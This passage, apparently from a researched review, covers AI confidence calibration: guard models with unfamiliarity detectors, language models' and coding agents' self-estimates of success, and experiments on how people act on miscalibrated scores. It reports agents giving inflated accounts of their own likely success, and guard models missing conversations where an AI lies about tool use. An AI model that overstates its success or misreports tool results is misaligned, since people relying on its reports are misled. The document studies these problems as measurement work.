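Feng and colleagues report that average recall, the share of unsafe conversations caught, rose from 38.8% to 45.7% including the familiar kinds of failure, and from 31.3% to 39.2% for the seven unfamiliar kinds alone. Nearly all of the gain came from failures that the guard model already caught fairly often. The detectors made very little difference on the three kinds the guard model almost never caught. Perplexity did not help with lies about tools because only a few words in those conversations were unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation diluted them.

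Adding detectors compared well with using a larger guard model. In a second model family, the smallest guard model with detectors matched or outperformed one about 20 times its size without them. An ensemble of five guard models caught slightly fewer failures than a single one, because the five models' scores were almost the same.

The detectors also flagged harmless conversations. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. If one in every hundred safe conversations were like these, the rate of false cues would roughly double, from 1% to 2%. After the researchers added just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, it flagged only 7.6%, with no loss of recall. But before making this fix, someone has to review the flagged conversations and recognise that they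 are harmless.

### What a detector adds to a confidence score

Detection is most useful for inputs that belong to none of the model's categories. The model can't be right about these inputs, so a warning is justified whenever the detector flags one. Confidence scores handle them poorly because softmax always divides a total probability of 1 among the known categories, even when none of them fits.

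Designers can also fit a detector to the training data before the system goes into use, without any record of past errors. Recalibration needs cases with known answers, and a separate monitor that predicts failure directly usually needs examples of failures. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving out the training images that the network misclassified raised the share of errors one detector caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

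Combining detectors of unfamiliar inputs with confidence scores gives mixed results. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to the confidence score, which improved detection of texture images for some models but did not clearly help on two other datasets. Adding a measure of unfamiliarity to a guard model's score gave more consistent gains, probably because those two scores overlap less than two scores from the same image classifier do.

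A detector can also show that conditions have changed for the whole system. Guérin and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unfamiliar inputs over time to detect a drop in performance. In the earlier example of a thousand tasks, the storm did not change the number of cues, but a detector that recognised storm images as unfamiliar would have flagged almost every task. If the user had then done all thousand by hand, they would have got 800 right instead of 570.

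However, if the AI and its error detector had worked as well in the storm as in fine weather, the same response would have lowered the total from 930 to 800. A rise in unfamiliar inputs is therefore a better reason to check some of the AI's answers than to hand over every task.

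## Can language models and AI agents predict their own failures?

Language models write free text instead of choosing among fixed categories, so no single softmax output gives their confidence in an answer. The problem is harder for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Studies of single answers show that a language model's estimate of whether it is correct can be quite informative, although it tends to be too high on hard questions. Agents did much worse in a February 2026 study of coding tasks, where their predicted success rates were at least twice their actual ones and their predictions barely separated the tasks they solved from those they failed.

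### Getting a self-estimate from a language model

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues tested whether language models can judge their own answers. They showed a model a question with the answer it had proposed, and used the probability it gave to the word "True" as its confidence. They also had models estimate the probability that they knew an answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), says the study found that large enough models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt was suitable. The study also found, according to the survey, that tuning a model on human feedback could make its reports less reliable and more overconfident.

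Four sources of a self-estimate are now common: token probabilities, stated confidence, agreement between samples, and trained probes.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and softmax gives a probability to every possible next token. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, its probability can serve as the confidence score. Longer answers are harder to score. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.35, so a long answer scores lower than a short one that is no more likely to be right. A model that is sure of the answer may also divide its probability among different wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Written reasoning also distorts token probabilities. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language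 Models*, point out that if a model's reasoning has already named option C, that text biases the probability of C as the final answer.

Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This adds almost no expense and works with commercial models whose internals users can't reach. The numbers tend to be high and round. In Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the confidence scores stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. Rounding limits discrimination, because no threshold can separate two answers that both score 85%. Even so, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in the three models where they compared the two. Lin and colleagues caution that a model writes its confidence in much the same way as it writes its explanations, which can leave out what influenced the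 answer. A stated number may therefore be right on average without reflecting what happened inside the model on a particular question.

Agreement between samples takes several runs. The model answers the same question repeatedly, and the share of runs that give the most common answer becomes the confidence score. To avoid counting different wordings as disagreement, a measure called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing:

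H = −Σ_g p_g log p_g

Here p_g is the share of answers in group g. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille, the share for Paris is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.80. If all ten agree, the entropy is 0 even if they are wrong, so the method misses any mistake the model makes consistently. An agent's actions are harder to group than its answers, because different database queries can return the same result and the same query can return different results after the data change.

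A trained probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the activations between its layers, and predicts whether the answer is right. It learns from answers that people have marked as right or wrong. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an estimator of this kind on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training it on 512 questions for each combination of model and question set. In all three combinations, it had a higher AUROC than seven alternatives, including token probabilities and semantic entropy. Probes take little enough compute to run at every step of an agent's work, but they need access to the model's internals. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions also predicts when an agent's actions are wrong.

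On a simple task, a language model's confidence scores can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones well. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on choosing which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, with the token probability of each option as the confidence score. After temperature scaling with T = 3.3, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09 and the AUROC was 0.88.

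### Confidence on hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Overall, the models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, and on spotting made-up answers. On science trivia and school reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident. This suggests that difficulty affects whether models are over- or underconfident, but the sets also differ in subject and format.

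The researchers therefore built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty of a question while keeping its form the same. A model receives a person's sex and the age they have already reached, and guesses their age at death. It then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the actual probability:

p = Σ_i S_i · q_i, for every age i from k − r to k + r

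Here k is the guess, r is the allowed error in years, S_i is the chance that the person survives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. It is easy to guess within 20 years for a man who has already reached 80, but very hard to guess within one year from a person's sex alone.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their actual chance of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and their actual chance was 92.0%. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence changing less with difficulty than accuracy does. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the models' chance of being right rose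 by 82 percentage points, but their confidence rose by only 46. A model that reported 60% confidence for every question would show an extreme version of the effect.

The same model could therefore cause both silent failures and false cues. Suppose an AI with these average figures assists a user. On the hardest questions, a user who would be right 20% of the time working alone should ignore the AI, but no cue appears because the AI's confidence is higher, at 34.2%. On the easiest questions, a user who would be right 85% of the time working alone would be warned against relying on the AI, even though it is right 92% of the time.

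Models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on LifeEval than ordinary chat models.

| | Actual chance of being right | Stated confidence | ECE | Correlation between confidence and actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.94 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.48 |

The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time, so both groups guessed almost equally well and differed mainly in how well they judged their guesses. This result may not carry over to other tasks. A model can calculate its chance of success on LifeEval from public life tables, which some of the models may have seen in training, but no such table exists for whether a software fix will work. Michael and colleagues also kept only the questions that every model answered in a usable format, which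 cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They dropped 54 answers of "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they could not score them.

### From one answer to many steps

A user who hands a task to an agent needs to know the probability that the whole task will succeed. One approach is to multiply together the agent's confidence at each step. If each step succeeds independently with a probability of 99%, a 10-step task succeeds about 90% of the time, a 50-step task 61% and a 100-step task 37%. Small errors in the agent's confidence compound in the same way. If the agent reports 99% at each step but the true rate is 98%, the estimate for a 50-step task is 61%, while the actual chance of success is 36%.

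Multiplication can also fail when every step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues prove this with an agent that takes two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% is calibrated for both, and the product is 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, the task actually succeeds 50% of the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. For any two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

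p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time both succeed 81% of the time if they are independent, but 85.5% of the time if their correlation is 0.5. An agent's steps are probably positively correlated, since an early mistake affects later decisions. Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps would then underestimate the agent's chance of completing them all, whereas overconfidence at each step makes the estimate too high. Lin and colleagues observed both effects. In short chains of questions, overconfidence had the larger effect, so the estimate was too high. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks carried out through text commands, the correlation had a substantial effect on longer runs.

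Multiplying also assumes that no failed step can be repaired, although agents often retry a command or change their plan. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), whose method Lin and colleagues describe, instead model the agent as moving between a few states. Suppose that an agent on track finishes the task with probability 0.2 at each step, gets stuck with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays on track. A stuck agent recovers with probability 0.1, fails for good with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays stuck. The chances of eventual success from the two states satisfy

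r_track = 0.2 + 0.7 r_track + 0.1 r_stuck
r_stuck = 0.1 r_track + 0.7 r_stuck

which gives 0.75 for an agent on track and 0.25 for a stuck one. A cue could appear when the agent gets stuck, provided that the software can tell which state it is in.

AI agents often have difficulty predicting their own failures. A tool may return outdated information, or accept a wrong input and return a result that looks valid, and nothing inside the language model reveals this. It may also be unclear whether a step was right until the task is over, which leaves few labelled steps for recalibration. Lin and colleagues recommend measuring calibration separately at several points in a run, because an average over the whole run can hide overconfidence that appears only late. When they did this with four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better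 than a baseline that used only the step number.

### What coding agents predicted

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. The tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files, and automated tests check the result. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 35%, 22% and 27% of the tasks, respectively.

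For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's probability of success. It could read the code but not run it or see the test results. Some estimates came before the attempt, from the task description and the existing code alone. Others came after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, or after the first agent had finished its patch (the proposed code change). Kaddour and colleagues used two prompts for the finished patches. The standard one asked whether the patch was correct, and the other told the agent to look for bugs before estimating.

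| When the agent gave its estimate | GPT: predicted success | Gemini: predicted success | Claude: predicted success | GPT: AUROC | Gemini: AUROC | Claude: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
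| Finished patch, standard prompt | 73% | 77% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Finished patch, told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| *Actual success* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* | | | |

With the standard prompt, the agents estimated at least a 70% chance of success for 72% of the patches that failed. A team that accepted every patch at or above that threshold without review would have missed those failures.

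The agents were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the attempt than after it, even though they had less information then. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts agents from how hard the task is. In one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a browser setting. The estimate rose to 82% after the agent saw a tidy patch, but the patch failed. The differences in AUROC are small, though, and could be due to chance. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, GPT's AUROC of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75.

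Kumaran and colleagues may have found a related effect in their latitude experiment. They gave the model its question a second time, usually with advice from a supposed second model, and either showed or hid its first answer. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. This effect could explain only part of the agents' overconfidence. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and both were overconfident about both sets of patches.

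Estimates made during the work were no more useful for most models. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (by 46 points, against 38), so a cue based on falling confidence would have been misleading. By the last checkpoint, Claude's average estimate was 17%, which was below its real success rate, and a user would have seen warnings on nearly every task. Gemini was a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, although it still predicted 67% success.

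Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates of a patch's chance of success by 12 to 15 points. With the standard prompt, it estimated 85% for a one-line addition to a library catalogue's code that later failed. When told to look for bugs, it found that another function would still leave out the new field, and estimated 25%. Across all tasks, the share of failed patches with an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. Looking for bugs raised the cost of the estimates from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

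It is less clear whether the bug-finding prompt helped the agents identify failures. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on failed patches and 11 points on correct ones, so the prompt made it more pessimistic without making it better at distinguishing the two. The other agents' estimates fell more on failed patches than on correct ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude), but neither difference was statistically significant.

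Agreement among the three models was not a reliable sign that their predictions were correct. Before the attempt, they agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

The tasks were hard, so the hard-easy effect probably accounts for some of the overconfidence, which may be smaller on routine work. The effect does not explain the low AUROCs, although uniformly hard tasks also vary less in difficulty, which makes successes harder to distinguish from failures.

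### Good calibration without knowing which tasks will fail

Kaddour and colleagues also recalibrated GPT's estimates from the standard prompt with Platt scaling. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. They do not describe fitting the scaling on separate tasks, so some of the improvement may come from fitting and testing it on the same 100 tasks.

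Platt scaling can calibrate an agent's confidence scores even when they barely separate successes from failures, because it only has to learn how often the agent succeeds. If the scores are almost the same for successes and failures, the best value of a, which multiplies the score, is close to zero. The constant b then determines the result, and every task gets nearly the same probability. With a = 0 and b = −0.62, that probability is 35%, which is calibrated because the agent succeeds on 35% of the tasks. The AUROC stays at 0.58 as long as a is above zero, because the order of the scores doesn't change.

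Suppose a user could complete 60% of these tasks alone. If the agent estimates its chance of success at about 73% on every task, no cues appear, and a user who delegates all 100 tasks gets 35 of them done. After recalibration the estimate is about 35%, a cue appears on every task, and a user who follows the cues gets 60 done. If cues appeared only on the 65 tasks the agent fails, the user would complete 39 of those (assuming the same 60% success rate), for a total of 74. From the recalibrated estimates, the user can learn to stop delegating this kind of work, but not which patches to check.

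The agents' success rates were better forecasts than their own estimates, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. Predicting GPT's actual success rate of 35% for every task gives a score of 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23, while GPT's own estimates scored 0.31 at best, with the bug-finding prompt. The same calculation gives 0.17 for Gemini, whose estimates scored 0.51 at best, and 0.20 for Claude, whose estimates scored 0.26 at best. To use this forecast, a designer would have to measure the success rate in advance and again whenever the tasks changed.

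### Training an agent on the outcomes of its attempts

The coding agents gave estimates in response to prompts, with no training for that purpose. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, to state at every step the probability that its whole attempt would succeed. The reward for each step's confidence c depends on the final outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

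reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

The model earns the most, on average, by stating the true probability. If attempts like the current one succeed 30% of the time, a stated confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, and a stated confidence of 0.9 earns only 0.43. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to earn more. Hathidara first trained it on recorded attempts in three text-based environments, with the following AUROCs for predicting the outcome from a step's confidence:

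| Environment | Before training | After training | Step count and output length alone | After training, with the effect of step count and length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The 10% of steps with the highest confidence belonged to successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before training. However, a baseline that used only the step count and the length of the model's output did better than the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. This is probably because successful attempts end early and failing ones continue, so a late step usually belongs to a failure. In later tests with a live ALFWorld agent, 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of all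 steps belonged to a successful attempt. Training still added something that the baseline lacks, as the last column shows. The figures in that column were between 0.48 and 0.53 before training.

Training a model's stated confidence can also make its token probabilities a worse predictor of success. Before training, token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence in all three environments. Training made the model more certain of its next words, including on steps that led to failure, and in WebShop the AUROC of the token-based score fell to 0.43. A developer who uses token probabilities to trigger cues would have to check them again after any further training.

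Hathidara then used four versions of the reward to train the live agent in ALFWorld as it made six attempts at each task. The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that improvement came from learning the base rate, as with Platt scaling, since average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. In the first three steps of an attempt, when the step count can't predict the outcome, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

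Nearly all of this improvement came from recognising which tasks the agent tends to fail. Hathidara found that in ALFWorld, training did not reliably improve the model's ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. The training method may explain this. For most tasks that the agent always fails, every attempt in the group fails, so the reward pushes confidence down at every step, including the first. The model learns that the agent tends to fail the task but has no successful attempt to compare with. In TextWorld, the model got better at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task in the early steps, but this gain disappeared over the full attempt.

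A system could therefore use the trained confidence to decide at the start whether to give a task to the agent or a person, but that confidence is much weaker evidence that an attempt in progress has gone wrong. Hathidara trained each version only once, and the live agent completed only about one in five ALFWorld tasks. A 14-billion-parameter version of the model improved less, from 0.70 to 0.73.

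### Whether self-prediction improves with capability

For single answers, some evidence suggests that more capable models judge themselves better. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration only in sufficiently large models, and on LifeEval the reasoning models were clearly ahead. But those models differed from the chat models in training and, in some cases, size and age, among other things, so the advantage may not come from general capability. Tuning a model on human feedback can also make it more useful while making its confidence less reliable.

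For agents, Kaddour and colleagues found no clear pattern among the three models they tested, and they did not study how overconfidence changes with scale. GPT solved the most tasks, but Claude's estimates of finished patches were better calibrated. All three were leading models at the start of 2026, but stronger ones have since been released, and their self-estimates need separate tests.

Tests of self-prediction can give a false impression of progress if they measure only calibration. Suppose an agent always predicts a 73% chance of success on a fixed set of tasks. If newer versions raise its real success rate from 35% to 73%, its calibration error falls from 38 points to zero, but it is no better at telling which tasks it will fail, and its AUROC stays at 0.5. When users give the agent harder work, its success rate drops and it becomes overconfident again. To find out whether self-prediction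 has improved, researchers would have to compare the AUROC of successive models on tasks that are equally hard for each model.

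## What do people do when the AI's confidence is wrong?

A wrong confidence score does harm only if people act on it, and in controlled experiments most people do. They rely on the AI more when its score is high and less when it is low, and few notice that the scores are inaccurate. Their trust falls when they see confident answers turn out to be wrong, but in ordinary use they often don't find out that an answer was wrong.

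### Scores ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's choice and its percentage confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was scripted, and 70% of its answers were right for every participant. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on which of three groups of 42 the participant was in. Participants practised on ten photographs, answered questions about the AI, and then judged 30 more photographs. They never learned which answers were right.

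| AI's average confidence | Noticed it was wrong | Adopted the AI's answer | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | – | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

Misuse is how often participants switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong, and disuse is how often they did not switch to it when it was right. Disuse is high in every group because it also counts photographs that participants had already got right. The gain is the change in participants' accuracy after they saw the AI's answer. People working without the AI were right about 65% of the time on these photographs, so confidence scores that were ten points off removed nearly half of the improvement the AI could provide.

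Participants changed their answers more often with the overconfident AI than with the calibrated one, but they rejected correct AI answers equally often, so the extra changes were almost all to wrong answers. With the underconfident AI, participants ignored correct answers that would have helped them. Participants' stated trust did not differ significantly among the three groups, so a designer who relied on questionnaires would have missed these differences in behavior.

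Li and colleagues conclude that people trust confidence scores too much, but their participants had almost no way to check the scores. They could only see how often the AI agreed with their own uncertain answers. Even with full feedback on the ten practice photographs, they would have learned little, because an AI that is right 80% of the time will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. Reliably telling 70% accuracy from 80% takes roughly 110 answers with known outcomes (for an 80% chance of detection at the usual one-sided 5% level).

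### Telling people that the scores are wrong

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants before the practice photographs whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. After each practice photograph, participants learned whether they had been right, and at the end of the practice they saw their own accuracy and the AI's. They again got no feedback on the 30 main photographs.

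About three quarters of the participants with miscalibrated AIs now recognised the problem, but their final accuracy hardly improved. The next table, calculated from the reported disuse rates and gains, shows what happened to the average participant's answers over the 30 photographs. It assumes that people who changed their answer switched to the AI's.

| AI's scores | Told about calibration | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain |
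|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | No | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Too low | Yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Correct | No | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Correct | Yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Too high | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Too high | Yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

When participants knew that the AI was overconfident, they gave up half as many right answers for wrong ones. They also rejected more of the AI's correct answers, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Participants who knew that the AI was underconfident should have relied on it more, but they barely did. Trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale in this group, and from 5.2 to 4.4 among those who knew that the AI was overconfident, although the AI was as accurate as before. Participants seem to have taken the miscalibrated confidence as a sign that the AI's answers were less accurate.

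The wording may have added to this, because the explanation of overconfidence gave the example of an AI that claims 90% and achieves 70%, a gap twice as large as the real one. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, so comparisons between the experiments are weaker than comparisons within each.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested a different kind of disclosure with 418 people in the UK, who each judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. For every lesion, they saw a melanoma score, a map of the image regions that influenced it, and a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the training data. One group also learned beforehand that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's output for the same lesion.

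This group remembered the message, but the message had small and inconsistent effects. The group differed from people who had received no examples in how well its trust ratings for individual cases matched the AI's performance, on three of six performance measures. In the questionnaire about the system as a whole, the differences disappeared once the analysis adjusted for how trusting people were at the start. Participants' trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

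The set of 15 cases that a participant happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, while what people had learned beforehand explained about 3%. The study's interpretation is that people pick up on the quality of the predictions they see. However, the set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself. If most people give trust ratings near 70% whatever they see, the match will differ between sets simply because the AI's accuracy differs.

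### Confident mistakes and hesitant right answers

Li and colleagues shifted all the scores together. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026) examined what happens when confidence is wrong on particular answers. The 184 participants were given 20 logic puzzles with five options each. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw a scripted AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had been right on about 26%.

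On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label was high when its answer was right and low when it was wrong, and accuracy rose by 20 points. On seven others, the label was high for wrong answers and low for right ones, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five puzzles had medium confidence labels.

Fregosi and colleagues call the two sets calibrated and miscalibrated, but they use the words more strictly than usual. They count any high-confidence error as miscalibrated, even if the AI's scores match its success rate overall. Their experiment compares scores that separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly with scores that rank them in reverse, and no realistic AI would produce only one kind or the other. It shows how people respond to high-confidence mistakes and low-confidence right answers.

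The researchers measured those responses as the ratio of worse choices to better ones. A value above 1 means that people made the worse choice more often.

| AI's answer | Confidence label | Worse choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Low | Giving up a right answer for the AI's | 0.14 |
| Wrong | High | Giving up a right answer for the AI's | 0.46 |
| Right | High | Keeping a wrong answer | 0.54 |
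| Right | Low | Keeping a wrong answer | 6.29 |

When the AI was wrong, high confidence made people more likely to give up a right answer, but most of those who started with one still kept it. Low confidence did more damage when the AI was right, because most people who had started with a wrong answer ignored the correction. People who are right only about a quarter of the time have few right answers to lose and many wrong ones to correct. The result may not hold for easier work, where users are usually right on their own and confident mistakes can mislead more of them. All participants also saw the puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result.

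Participants rated the AI's advice as slightly more useful when the label fitted the answer (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Whether the label showed high or low confidence made a bigger difference. Participants rated high-confidence advice at 2.48 and low-confidence advice at 1.87.

Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. This could work when people give too little weight to advice that is better than their own judgement. Exaggerated confidence did not help in the city experiment, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than the participants.

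### What accurate confidence can do

Accurate confidence scores change behaviour in the right direction, and among pilots they also improved results. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

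In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing people a model's confidence improved their trust calibration but not their decisions. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, paying them a small amount for each right answer and deducting a smaller amount for each wrong one. After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more with the model's help. Half of the participants saw its confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

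People who saw the model's confidence figures used its predictions more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. Yet the figures did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final decisions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the model's errors and people's. When the model was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, and when it was unsure, they found the decision hard too and their own answers were no better than the model's.

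The model was right 75% of the time on these cases and people were right 65% of the time. People were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so the best policy was to accept every prediction, and a cue telling people when to take over could only have reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also told some participants that they had information the model lacked, the marital status of the person in each case, but this made no significant difference. With nine participants in each of eight conditions, the experiment could have missed small effects.

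The pilots may have gained more because they had their own expertise to fall back on and could see whether a response was working and change it. The two studies differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

In another experiment on icing aids, Sarter and colleagues found that accurate advice improved how pilots handled ice, but inaccurate advice left them performing worse than with no aid. The harm was greatest in unfamiliar icing conditions and with displays that told pilots what to do rather than only describing the state of the aircraft. A cue as direct as the drone experiment's speech bubble might therefore do the most harm when the estimate behind it is wrong.

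### Trust after confident errors

When people learn which answers were wrong, a few confident errors can change their behaviour for a long time. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw a question with a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and decided whether the answer was right. They then bet up to 10 cents on that decision and immediately learned the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

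In the control group, the AI was right on 70% of the 60 questions. Its confidence ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. These scores were too low on average, but they separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.96. Participants learned to use the scores and bet more as the game went on. On questions 11 to 15, one other group saw five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, and another saw five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40%. The AI then went back to normal for the remaining 45 questions.

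The five confident errors lowered the average bet by about 1.4 cents, and bets stayed low to the end of the game. Participants also judged less accurately when the AI was right. From question 16 onwards they earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group. The hesitant right answers lowered bets less, but participants who saw them earned almost as little, 4.2 cents per question.

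Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet after question 40 | Right judgements after question 40 | Total won after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 147 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 118 cents |

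A single confident error had no significant effect on bets. Bets fell with each additional error up to about five and then levelled off, while earnings kept falling.

It is debatable how much of this caution was a mistake. By question 15, a participant in the five-error group had seen five wrong answers with confidence above 70% and probably only two or three right ones. Betting less was sensible, and participants had no way to know that the bad run was over. By the end, they would have seen about 12 more right answers at that confidence level and no more wrong ones, so some recovery in their bets was justified, but the bets recovered little. The bets also measure something slightly different from trust in the AI. Participants bet on their own judgment of whether each answer was right, so a low bet means that they were unsure, and someone who was certain that the AI was wrong would have bet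 high.

The effect also spread to other subjects. In another version, the questions covered trivia and mathematics, and the AI made confident errors in only one of them. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. An AI that is overconfident in one area can therefore lose users' trust in areas where its confidence scores are accurate.

### Responding to an alarm and relying on its silence

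Research on alarms separates two kinds of trust that confidence experiments usually measure together. Meyer named them compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to do what an alert prompts and reliance as the tendency to take no action as long as there is no alert. This meaning of "reliance" is narrower than the usual one, which covers any use of an AI's output.

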